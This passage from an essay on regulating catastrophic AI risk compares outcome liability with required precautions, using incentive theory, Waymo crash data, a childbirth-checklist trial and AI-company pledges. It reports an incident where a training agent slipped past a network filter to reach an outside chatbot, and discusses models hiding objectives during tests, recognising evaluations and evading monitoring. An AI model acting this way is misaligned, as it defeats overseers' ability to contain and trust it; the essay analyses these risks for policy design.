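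That belief would have to come from knowledge of how the developer built the system, which seems to favour input-based accountability. But Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer with no other knowledge should put its chance of succeeding next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far short of what an airliner needs. The calculation also assumes that someone could tell the ten earlier products were ultra-reliable. A developer therefore cannot show that its safety procedures work by citing years of following them without a disaster. It needs other evidence, such as experiments on what the procedures prevent.

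A clean record also goes out of date. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only running the software for a long time afterwards can show that it didn't. They add that software reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another. AI companies replace their leading models within months and connect them to new tools, so much of a developer's record covers systems it no longer sells.

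### When harm is frequent

The outcome record becomes useful when there are enough injuries to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the same distance. With rates so far apart, about 1.5 million miles would typically be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the cars were safer. The developer in the running example needs 331 years to reach the same odds.

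Waymo did this analysis itself and had to make adjustments. For example, police records miss many crashes between human drivers, so it raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% that go unreported. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study that also found a large difference. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

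The evidence gets weaker quickly as crashes get more serious. Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta or Los Angeles, so its charts show a 100% reduction for both cities. In Atlanta the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. Cars no safer than humans would have had roughly a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles the cars had driven 67 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about ten, and cars no safer than humans would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having none. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because catastrophic crashes are rare and the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped.

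Even with all these miles, Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by using a safety case, a structured argument based largely on testing, rather than its crash record. A new version has no record of its own when it is released. Waymo then uses the crash data to check whether its decision was right.

AI companies also cause harms that happen often enough for a regulator to count, such as errors in a customer's accounts. The regulator can judge companies by their results on these harms. But it can learn little about the risk of catastrophe from a low rate of everyday errors unless the same precautions prevent both. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes and may be more closely related to them than everyday errors are.

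### Punishing rare failures severely

Outcome liability can work even if nobody learns whether the developer was careful. If catastrophes are rare, the law could compensate with larger penalties, just as a railway with few ticket inspectors can charge a high fine for travelling without a ticket.

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives conditions under which contracts based only on outcomes can come arbitrarily close to the first best, the result the principal could get by observing the agent's care directly. In his lecture slides, Holmström (2018) describes the method in Mirrlees's example as punishing very rare failures very severely.

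Rare, large penalties work best when performance varies continuously. Suppose a performance score equals care plus normally distributed luck, and a careful agent scores one standard deviation higher on average than a careless one. If the principal punishes only scores more than three standard deviations below the careful average, a careless agent is about 17 times as likely to be punished as a careful one. At five standard deviations the ratio is about 110, and at ten it is about 15,000. By lowering the threshold and raising the penalty, the principal can deter carelessness while almost never punishing careful agents, who then need hardly any extra pay for bearing risk.

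A heavier and rarer penalty is always a little better. Holmström noted in 1979 that a best contract may therefore not exist unless the theorist limits pay. He considered such limits realistic because an agent cannot lose more than it has. His slides add that an agent who acts repeatedly can game the scheme. If the agent sees during the year that its score can no longer be terrible, it has little reason to keep working.

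The running example has no score, only a catastrophe or its absence, but a similar argument applies. Let *c* be the cost of care, *p_L* the chance of catastrophe with low care and *p_H* the chance with high care. Let *D* be the utility gap, meaning how much worse off the developer is after a catastrophe than after a clean year. Care costs *c* and reduces the expected loss by (*p_L* − *p_H*) · *D*, so the developer takes care if

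D ≥ c / (p_L − p_H)

At the smallest gap that works, a careful developer expects to lose

p_H · D = c / (p_L/p_H − 1)

This expression depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If both become a hundred times smaller, the penalty must become a hundred times larger, but a careful developer pays it a hundred times less often. For a risk-neutral developer, *D* is an amount of money. The table compares catastrophes with the 90% accurate audit from the earlier contract example.

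| What triggers the penalty | Probability if careless | Probability if careful | Penalty needed | Expected yearly penalty if careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed audit | 0.9 | 0.1 | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.001 | $11.1 billion | $11.1 million |
| Catastrophe, a hundred times rarer | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | $1.11 trillion | $11.1 million |

If the developer could pay any amount, the catastrophe would be a slightly better trigger than the audit, because its likelihood ratio is 10 and the audit's is 9, and nobody would have to run an audit. So rarity alone is not a good argument against outcome liability. The developer in this example can't reach Mirrlees's ideal, though. The catastrophe's likelihood ratio stays at 10 whatever the penalty, so a careful developer always faces an expected loss of a ninth of the cost of care.

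### More than a developer can lose

The penalty cap makes rarity a problem. Suppose the developer in the running example can lose at most $10 billion, either because a statute limits its liability or because that is all it owns. Care would then reduce its expected penalties by 0.009 × $10 billion, or $90 million a year. Since care costs $100 million, a developer interested only in profit would not pay for it. If a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that decision costs the public an average of $9 billion a year.

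The same developer would take care if the cap were $11.1 billion. Some AI companies could pay that much, so outcome liability might work on them for a risk of this size. It would not work on a start-up with $500 million, whose model might be just as dangerous, because being careful would reduce its expected penalties by only $4.5 million a year. Even the richer company would not take an equally effective precaution that cost $1 billion a year, because the penalty would have to be $111 billion.

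In the rarer case, the required penalty is $1.11 trillion. Few companies are worth that much, and one that had just caused a catastrophe would probably be worth far less. If the penalty were capped at $10 billion, care would save the developer an average of only $900,000 a year in penalties. The precaution may still be worth its cost to the public. If the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, care would prevent an average of $900 million of harm a year at a cost of $100 million. Compulsory insurance can raise the cap, but insurers' funds are limited too.

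Treating care as all-or-nothing also understates the required penalty. Suppose the developer can choose any amount of care, and that each unit costs the same and divides the risk by about 2.7. Reducing the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 2.3 units and costs $100 million, or about $43 million per unit. The developer will add care only while the resulting drop in its expected penalty exceeds the cost of that care. With a penalty of $11.1 billion, it would stop when the risk had fallen to about 0.4%. Bringing the risk down to 0.1% would take a penalty of about $43 billion, because each further unit of care removes less risk than the one before and so saves the developer less in expected penalties.

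### Why weak evidence needs high stakes

By one calculation, an audit provides as much information as a thousand years of outcomes. The other calculation shows that the expected penalty for a careful developer does not depend on how rare the catastrophe is. Both are correct, and Holmström's model connects them.

Let *u* be the developer's utility from pay and penalties, and *V(a)* the burden of care. When the developer has chosen the level of care that suits it best, a little more care must bring in exactly as much expected utility as it costs:

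E[u · fₐ/f] = V′(a)

Since *fₐ/f* averages zero, the left side is the covariance between *u* and *fₐ/f*. A covariance cannot be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and the variance of *fₐ/f* is the Fisher information *I(a)*. It follows that

Var(u) ≥ V′(a)² / I(a)

The less informative the evidence, the more the developer's payoff must vary to create the same incentive. If the evidence is an audit with information of 1, the variance of the payoff must be at least *V′(a)*². If the only evidence is whether a catastrophe with a probability of 0.001 occurs, the minimum variance is about 1,000 times larger, so the minimum standard deviation is about 32 times larger.

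As the catastrophe becomes rarer, the required utility gap grows but the expected loss stays the same. When *p* = *p₀* · exp(−*a*), the gap has to be *V′(a)/p*, and the developer suffers it with probability *p*, so the expected loss is always *V′(a)*. Mirrlees's principal can accept the huge variance because nearly all of it comes from an event that hardly ever happens to a careful agent.

A cap limits how far a larger penalty can make up for this. If the utility gap can be no larger than *B*, the incentive *V′(a)* can be no larger than *p* · *B*, so making the catastrophe a hundred times rarer makes the strongest possible incentive a hundred times weaker. Poor evidence then leads to less care, whereas without a cap it mostly means that the contract needs a larger penalty.

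### Late, disputed and uncollectable penalties

The running example assumes that the company pays the penalty immediately and with certainty. A real catastrophe might come years after the carelessness that caused it, for instance if thieves copied a badly protected model and someone later used it to build a weapon. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a penalty due in ten years as if it were about 39% as large. The $11.1 billion penalty would have to rise to $28.8 billion to have the same effect.

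Companies can also delay pay until more evidence is available. Holmström points out that the informativeness principle implies pay should depend on late information if it is valuable. He thinks companies have let executives sell their shares too soon. An AI company could hold back part of its managers' pay for ten years and cancel it after a serious accident. This would at least affect the people who made the decision, even though they may have left the company by the time it is sued. But they can lose only what the company has held back, which is tiny compared with the harm.

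Victims must also prove who caused the harm. Several developers' models may have contributed, along with a criminal who misused them, and the records may have been destroyed. If the developer expects a court to hold it responsible for only one in four of the catastrophes it causes, the penalty must be four times as large, or $44.4 billion. A ten-year delay raises that to about $115 billion.

Courts can also make the opposite mistake and blame a developer for something it did not do. Suppose this adds 0.001 to a developer's yearly chance of being penalized, whether or not it is careful. The difference between a careful and a careless developer's chances stays the same, so a penalty of $11.1 billion is still enough, but a careful developer now expects to pay $22.2 million a year instead of $11.1 million. Very large penalties make such mistakes expensive, and judges may be reluctant to impose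 these penalties when they doubt the evidence.

After the worst harms, nobody may be able to collect a penalty. A catastrophe could kill the people who would have sued or destroy the courts, and humans could not fine the developer of an AI system that had taken control from them. The developer can ignore any penalty that would be due only in those circumstances, however large. If care reduced the risk of every kind of catastrophe equally, and no penalty could be collected after half of them, the penalty for the other half would have to double to $22.2 billion. No penalty for causing a catastrophe would give the developer a reason to take a precaution that prevented only those after which nobody could collect.

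The developer's owners and staff would have their own reason to prevent such a disaster, because they would be among the victims. But they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, and some may believe that a rival would cause the same disaster if they held back. The law can add to their incentive only by acting before the disaster, on evidence other than the harm itself.

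## Choosing inputs that lower risk and can be checked

A regulator that acts before a disaster has to decide which precautions to require. Four questions help to screen a candidate input:

1. Does it lower the chance of harm, and what is the evidence?
2. Can an outsider verify that the developer has performed it?
3. Can the developer perform it in form without producing the benefit?
4. Will it still matter for the next generation of models?

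The regulator's response should depend on which question gets a bad answer. If there is no good reason to think that an input lowers risk, the regulator should drop it, however easy it is to check. If the input works but outsiders can't see it, the regulator can pay for monitoring or make the developer admit inspectors. If a developer could do the activity carelessly and still comply, the regulator should require a result, such as a successful drill, rather than an activity. If an input will soon be out of date, the requirement should have an expiry date. Insurers and customers can use the same questions when they write contracts.

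### A checklist that staff followed

Mant and Hicks could judge hospitals by their treatment records because clinical trials had shown that the treatments worked. But requiring a package of precautions can do less good than expected even when good evidence supports them, as a large trial in India showed.

Semrau and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India*, tested BetterBirth, a programme that coached birth attendants to use a World Health Organization checklist. They matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs and randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive eight months of coaching. The checklist covers practices that earlier research had linked to better outcomes, such as washing hands and giving the mother a drug right after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding.

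Observers in 30 of the facilities watched 4,888 births and counted how many of 18 essential practices the attendants performed. Two months into the programme, attendants performed 73% of the practices at the coached facilities and 42% at the others. At 12 months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

The researchers also recorded outcomes for about 157,000 births. Within seven days, the baby had died, or the mother had died or had severe complications, in 15.1% of cases at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 17% reduction in risk to an 18% increase, so the programme may have had a modest benefit that the trial did not detect.

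A regulator with only the checklist data would have declared the programme a success. Attendants may have skipped the practices that mattered most, or measured a woman's blood pressure without treating her when it was high. Some deaths may have resulted from a lack of things no checklist could supply, such as access to surgery. The researchers learned of the problem only because harm was frequent enough to measure. AI catastrophes are too rare for that, so a regulator may never find out that the precautions it requires are useless.

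For AI, the best available evidence usually concerns a step on the way to harm. For example, a regulator can hire skilled intruders to attack a system with and without a particular security control, and compare how often they get in. This is weaker evidence than a trial that counts deaths, but much better than an argument that the control sounds sensible.

### Six candidates

The table gives rough answers for six inputs that regulators, companies or researchers have proposed.

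| Input | Does it lower the chance of harm? | Can an outsider verify it? | Can a developer do it in form only? | Will it matter for the next models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power for safety | Plausibly, if the research is good | Only with usage records and an agreed definition | Easily, by relabelling other work | Yes, if it is a share of current capacity |
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Yes, if a bad result changes the release | Partly, if outsiders can run their own tests | Yes, by making little effort to bring out the ability | Only with new tests, and models may recognise those |
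| Security controls | Yes, against theft and intrusion | Yes, by hiring intruders | Yes, if paperwork is enough | Yes, but attackers improve too |
| Monitoring of internal model use | Yes, if somebody acts on the alerts | Yes, by staging incidents | Yes, by ignoring alerts | Uncertain, because models may learn to evade it |
| Waiting period before using a new model for AI research | Perhaps, by buying time | Only with records of internal use | Yes, by using a nearly finished version | Yes, if the length can change |
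| Tested ability to halt a model | Yes, once somebody has noticed a problem | Yes, by surprise drill | Not easily, if the drill is realistic | Yes, with new drills for each system |

No input does well on every question, and the inputs that are easiest to state are often hard to check. Any list may also lead developers to neglect safety work that isn't on it.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. By May 2024 both leaders of the team doing this research had resigned and the company had dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited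 people familiar with the team's work who said that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI published no account of how it divided its computing power, and no auditor was responsible for checking. Insiders could observe the shortfall and told a journalist about it, but outsiders could not verify it.

Full access to the records might not have settled the matter either, because the pledge had several possible meanings. For example, a company that has 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubles its capacity every year uses 1,500 units over four years. If safety research gets 20 units every year, it gets 80 in all, or about 5% of the total. If a single allocation of 20 units has to last all four years, the share is 1.3%. If the pledge means a fifth of everything, safety research gets 300 units.

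A regulator could remove this ambiguity by requiring companies to devote a share of their current computing capacity to safety research each quarter, and an inspector could check the share against logs of which team ran each job. Companies could still relabel other work as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more pleasant to use, so a company that was short of safety research could count that training towards its quota. A share grows with the company and doesn't commit anyone to a particular method, so it could outlast most lists of tests. But this flexibility also means it guarantees very little about what the researchers do.

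### Six weeks and fourteen days

A date seems much simpler. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing AI development enough to manage its risks. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* announces that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.)

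An inspector with access to Anthropic's computers could confirm when pretraining began, but not that it had been delayed, because only the company's plans show when it would otherwise have begun. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public sham would lead someone to blow the whistle. That is some reassurance, but a regulator would do better to have the plans in advance.

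The effect on risk is harder to establish than the date. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company loses much less than six weeks of progress because the rest of its research continues while the new model is delayed.

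However, Amodei wrote that the six weeks were primarily for improving the model's alignment, meaning how well its aims match those its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. If Anthropic closed a serious security hole in that time, the delay may have done a great deal of good, but the timetable would be the same if it had used the time badly. A regulator that wants better security should therefore require it and check for it directly.

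Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on improving the capabilities of future models, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei proposes that the law begin with 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. Lifland reports the following median estimates.

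| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day waiting period thus appears to delay superintelligence by more than six weeks without pretraining does, but the two are not directly comparable, because the waiting period applies repeatedly and the pause in pretraining happens once. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. These estimates are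 the best evidence on the effect of a waiting period, but they are forecasts, not trial results. They all rest on one group's theory of how AI speeds up AI research, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

A waiting period is also difficult to check, because the inspector needs to know who used the model inside the company and what for. A developer could do the forbidden research with a nearly finished version before training officially ended, or describe the research as safety work. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Checking that cap would require much the same records as checking OpenAI's 20% pledge.

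Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, could help with all these inputs. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who can read the plans and the job logs could tell a real delay from a natural gap. But what evaluators learn is verifiable in the economist's sense only if they are free to disclose it to a regulator or a court.

### Controls that outsiders can try to defeat

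Security controls are easier to assess, because outsiders can test them by attacking them. Break-ins at ordinary companies are common, so engineers know a good deal about what stops intruders. Security can also prevent harms that no test of a finished model would reveal. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could misuse a company's research discoveries even if the company never built a dangerous model.

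A certificate that a developer has a security policy is weak evidence of security, since a company can write a policy and ignore it. It would be stronger evidence if a hired team spent a month trying to copy a decoy file of model weights and failed. That result would soon go out of date, because more capable models are more valuable to steal and can help attackers break in.

Monitoring is useful only when combined with the power to act. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which an agent that OpenAI was training found a gap in a network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by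 hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An audit that checked only whether OpenAI monitored its agents would have given it a pass despite this delay.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. *Control Room*, the company's account of its system for halting models, states that the system can stop the output of any model on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system should keep working when other systems fail, and if it goes down, the models should stop.

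An inspector can test these promises with surprise drills, for example by choosing a job at random, ordering a halt and timing it, then switching off Control Room to see whether the models stop. By the rule of three, 60 drills without a failure would give 95% confidence that the chance of failure in a similar drill is below about 5%.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, though. Someone or something must first notice the problem and decide to act, and a drill that begins with an order to stop measures neither. A better drill would begin with a harmless staged escape and time everything up to the halt. If staff in September had decided to intervene as soon as they acknowledged the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the first query. OpenAI has also tried to remove the human delay in some cases. According to the Japanese news report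 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has got online.

Even a perfect drill shows only that OpenAI can stop a model on its own research computers, which doesn't help if thieves are running a copy elsewhere. Stan notes that large models run across many data centres and the developer may not control all of them. A halt also comes too late to prevent damage that an agent does in seconds, and a more capable model might be able to interfere with the monitoring that triggers the halt. Governor Gavin Newsom of California recognised part of this problem in September, when he ordered state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

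### What a passed test can show

Developers use dangerous-capability tests to find out, for instance, whether a model can help a novice build a biological weapon. Such a test lowers risk only if a bad result leads the developer to delay the release or add safeguards. A developer can also run the test without revealing what the model can do, by giving it poor tools or too little time.

Outsiders often have too little information to notice. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, write that when developers claim outside experts found that a model gives no serious help towards such weapons, they almost never publish the test protocol or the reasons for the chosen threshold. Some secrecy is justified, because the test questions could help an attacker. For such cases, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential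 review by qualified outsiders. If even that is impossible, they would let the developer describe the result but not use it to justify releasing the model. They propose this rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but a regulator could adopt it too.

A deeper objection applies even when the tests are honest and open to review. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of behaviour cannot support a claim that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning aims it conceals from its developers. A model that hides such an aim during every test produces the same results as a model without one. This possibility is realistic, because models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes (cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues).

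In the language of the informativeness principle, the likelihood ratio is 1 if the hiding is perfect, and the test is worthless as evidence on that question. It is worth something if the hiding sometimes fails. Let *h* be the chance that a model with a hidden objective conceals it throughout the tests, and suppose that a model without one always passes. Then

odds of a hidden objective after a pass = *h* × odds before

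If the regulator began with a 10% suspicion and *h* is one half, a pass reduces the suspicion to about 5%. Seth and Sankarapu are right that a pass is not proof, but it can still be evidence. However, nobody knows *h*, and it probably rises as models become more capable. Running more tests may not help much, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. A model that displays a dangerous ability must have it, so a failed test is more conclusive than a pass. The strongest reason to require such tests is therefore to catch the models that fail.

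Seth and Sankarapu accept this asymmetry. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for measuring bias and for showing that a capability is present. They are less clear about limits on capability, accepting tests as evidence of narrow limits but not of limits on catastrophic capability. They may draw this distinction because a catastrophic capability could take many forms, and testers may not think of the right one.

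One proposal is for developers to add evidence from inside the model. In one result cited in support, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, an honest answer would be roughly 20 to 100 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged. But researchers obtained these figures on scenarios they had built, with access to the model that outside inspectors don't normally have.

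The proposed pilot would combine three kinds of internal evidence from the developer: a classifier of this sort, a demonstration that disabling particular components weakens the behaviour in question, and a comparison of the model before and after its safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, and an outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment. Parts of this are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones. The pilot covers only claims that a verifier can decide with test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, so it could succeed completely without establishing that any model has no hidden objectives.

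In reply to the objection that aviation and medicine manage well with tests and safety cases, Seth and Sankarapu argue that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than anyone understands how AI models fail. OpenAI partly agrees. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) treats safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Westover is more pessimistic and expects that auditors, under pressure to let progress continue and without agreed standards, would end up approving dangerous models. That is a forecast, but BetterBirth is a reason to take it seriously, because there too the required steps were easier to produce than the benefit.

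Another objection is that a developer can limit the damage a model could do, whatever its aims, for example by restricting its internet access and monitoring it. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often concern the model itself, and that evidence about the model and evidence about the controls should complement each other. Their answer is a better criticism of the laws than of the controls. A regulator that cannot verify the absence of hidden objectives can instead require containment that would hold even if the model had them, and have a team test the containment by trying to break it.

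## The cost of specifying the right inputs

A regulator may require the wrong input even if it can verify compliance perfectly. The main argument against input duties is that the developer built the model and usually knows better than the regulator which precautions will work on it. Suppose a law requires a network filter around every test environment, but one company's engineers know that their agents are more likely to get out through a shared file store. The company can install the filter and pass the inspection, and its agents could still get out through the file store. It could tell the regulator about this risk, but a company that only wanted to avoid paying for the filter would make a similar claim, and the regulator would need to understand the system well to tell which claim was true.

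Outcome liability gives the company a reason to use this specific knowledge without having to convince anyone else of it.

### When effort is visible but its value is not

In Raith's 2008 model, an agent chooses how much effort *a* to put into a single task, and each unit of effort is worth either 1 + *t* or 1 − *t* to the principal. Only the agent knows which. The principal sees the outcome and a signal of effort, whose quality depends on a parameter *k*. The agent has limited liability, so its pay cannot fall below a minimum. Raith found that some outcome-based pay is optimal even when the signal measures effort perfectly. In Holmström's model, by contrast, a perfect signal makes the outcome redundant because the principal knows how much effort it wants.

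A version with simple numbers shows where the gain comes from. Suppose that effort costs the agent *a*²/2, that both values of *t*'s sign are equally likely, and that the principal can measure *a* exactly. If the principal has to fix the level of effort in advance, its average gain is

a − a²/2

The best it can do is to require *a* = 1 and pay the agent 1/2 to cover the cost, which leaves it with 1/2. An agent that used its knowledge would choose *a* = 1 + *t* when effort was productive and *a* = 1 − *t* when it was not. The average gain would then be

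(1 + t²)/2

With *t* = 0.5, that is 0.625 instead of 0.5, so ignoring the agent's knowledge wastes a fifth of what the task could produce.

The principal can recover nearly all of this by refunding 99% of the agent's measured cost and adding 1% of the benefit. The agent then keeps 1% of the difference between benefit and cost, so it does best by maximizing that difference. The principal keeps about 0.619. A small stake in the outcome is enough because the agent bears only a small part of the cost. If the signal of effort is poor, the agent can collect refunds for work it did not do, and more of its pay has to depend on results.

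Refunding part of the cost of care matters for catastrophes because it reduces the penalty needed to deter carelessness. In the running example, care costs $100 million a year and the penalty must be $11.1 billion. If a customer or government refunded 99% of the cost, the developer would bear only $1 million a year, and a penalty of $111 million would be enough. Even a start-up might be able to pay that. But someone would have to audit the bills, because the developer would have a strong incentive to label other work as safety work.

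### Two precautions, one of which works

Most input duties specify both what a developer must do and how much of it. Suppose there are two precautions against a catastrophe, each costing $50 million per model. Only one works for each model, and it cuts the chance of a catastrophe over the model's life from 1% to 0.1%. The developer knows which one works, while the regulator picks correctly 70% of the time.

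If the regulator requires its own choice of precautions, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 1%, or 0.37%. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus the average cost of the harm, for a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage and for one that does $1 trillion.

| Arrangement | Spending on precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost if harm is $10 billion | Total cost if harm is $1 trillion |
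|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator requires its pick | $50 million | 0.37% | $87 million | $3.75 billion |
| Regulator requires both | $100 million | 0.1% | $110 million | $1.1 billion |
| Developer chooses and buys the right one | $50 million | 0.1% | $60 million | $1.05 billion |
| Developer chooses and buys neither | $0 | 1% | $100 million | $10 billion |

For the smaller harm, the argument against input duties is strong. Requiring both precautions costs more than doing nothing, and requiring the regulator's pick wastes $27 million compared with letting a well-motivated developer choose. For the larger harm, requiring both is almost as good as knowing what the developer knows, because a wasted $50 million is small compared with the damage. Requiring both becomes better than requiring one once the harm exceeds about $18.5 billion.

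Leaving the choice to the developer works only if the developer would face a penalty of at least $5.6 billion, which is the precaution's $50 million price divided by the 0.9-percentage-point fall in risk. A company that could lose $10 billion would buy the right precaution, but one that could lose only $500 million would buy neither. With $1 trillion of harm at stake, a regulator should leave the choice open only if it is more than 99% sure that the developer will buy the right precaution.

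The developer's knowledge also has to be very good. If it picked the right precaution 95% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.145% and the total cost about $1.5 billion, which is worse than requiring both precautions. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would buy the second precaution as a backup, but one that could lose at most $10 billion would not, because the backup would cut its expected penalties by only $4.5 million.

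The example makes the regulator's job too easy by giving it a complete list of only two precautions. If there were 20 candidates and only one worked, requiring them all would cost $1 billion per model. With $1 trillion at stake, that would still be better than requiring the regulator's pick from the original pair, but the same engineers would have to implement all 20 and might do each one badly. If the precaution that works isn't on the list, the developer gains nothing by implementing everything on it. This second problem is more serious for AI, because a new model may fail in ways that no regulator has thought of.

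### Knowing which precaution works and choosing it

A company may know which precaution works and still prefer another. Hueth and Melkonyan (2003), in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*, model a polluting firm whose wealth is smaller than the damage it could do. The firm can rank the available technologies by how well they prevent pollution, while the regulator knows only of one that is better than a random pick. One technology also brings the firm a private benefit, and it may not be the one that prevents the most pollution.

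In their model, the regulator should prescribe a technology when it knows nearly as much as the firm and pollution is expensive to measure. It should penalize pollution when a penalty large enough to change the firm's behaviour is unlikely to bankrupt it. When the regulator can cheaply monitor the firm's day-to-day work, it may do better to combine monitoring with a penalty. Monitoring ensures the firm operates its technology diligently, so the penalty only has to influence which technology the firm picks.

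The same division of labour helps with the two precautions. Suppose the one that doesn't work would make the product faster, which is worth $20 million to the developer. If the law requires the developer to buy at least one precaution but lets it choose which, the developer can no longer save money by buying neither. The penalty then only has to outweigh the $20 million, so $2.2 billion is enough instead of $5.6 billion. The regulator doesn't need to know which precaution works, but its list of acceptable precautions has to include the one that does and exclude anything a developer could do for show.

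### Canada and Armenia

The standard theory of hidden effort predicts that employers will tie pay less closely to results when luck affects those results more, because employees dislike the risk. The evidence fits this prediction poorly. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected 11 studies of executives' pay, of which three found the predicted pattern, three found the opposite and five found no relationship. Three studies of sharecropping all found that farmers kept a larger share of the output where returns were more uncertain, and research on franchised shops also suggested that incentives were stronger where uncertainty was greater.

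Prendergast explains this with the example of a construction company that runs projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, watches what the manager does and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know what the manager should do. It could check that the manager was busy, but not that the work was useful, so it lets the manager decide and ties pay to the project's profit. Uncertainty makes results a noisier measure of effort, but it also makes headquarters' instructions worse, and the second effect can be larger.

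Advanced AI looks similar to the Armenian case, because people outside a company have little experience with its newest model. A regulator's list of approved precautions is therefore likely to be poor. By this argument, the regulator should let developers choose their own precautions and hold them accountable for results.

As Prendergast emphasizes, the argument depends on having good measures of results. A manager could falsify the accounts to keep a failing project going, and if that is easier in Armenia than in Canada, the company may do better to pay for inputs in Armenia after all. Sharecropping and franchising fit his theory because a harvest and a shop's revenue are easy to measure. A regulator of catastrophic AI risk doesn't know which precautions are right and has almost no results to measure.

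### Paying doctors for care or for results

*Different Strokes for Different Folks* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of contract in an experiment in rural Karnataka, India. The experiment randomly assigned private maternity-care providers to one of three contracts between 2012 and 2014. The input contract paid for following World Health Organization guidelines on care during pregnancy, at birth and afterwards. The output contract paid for low rates of severe bleeding after birth (post-partum haemorrhage), pre-eclampsia, sepsis and newborn death. A control group received the same guidelines but no performance pay. Both incentive contracts could pay up to about 150,000 rupees (then about $2,700), slightly more than 15% of a specialist doctor's salary.

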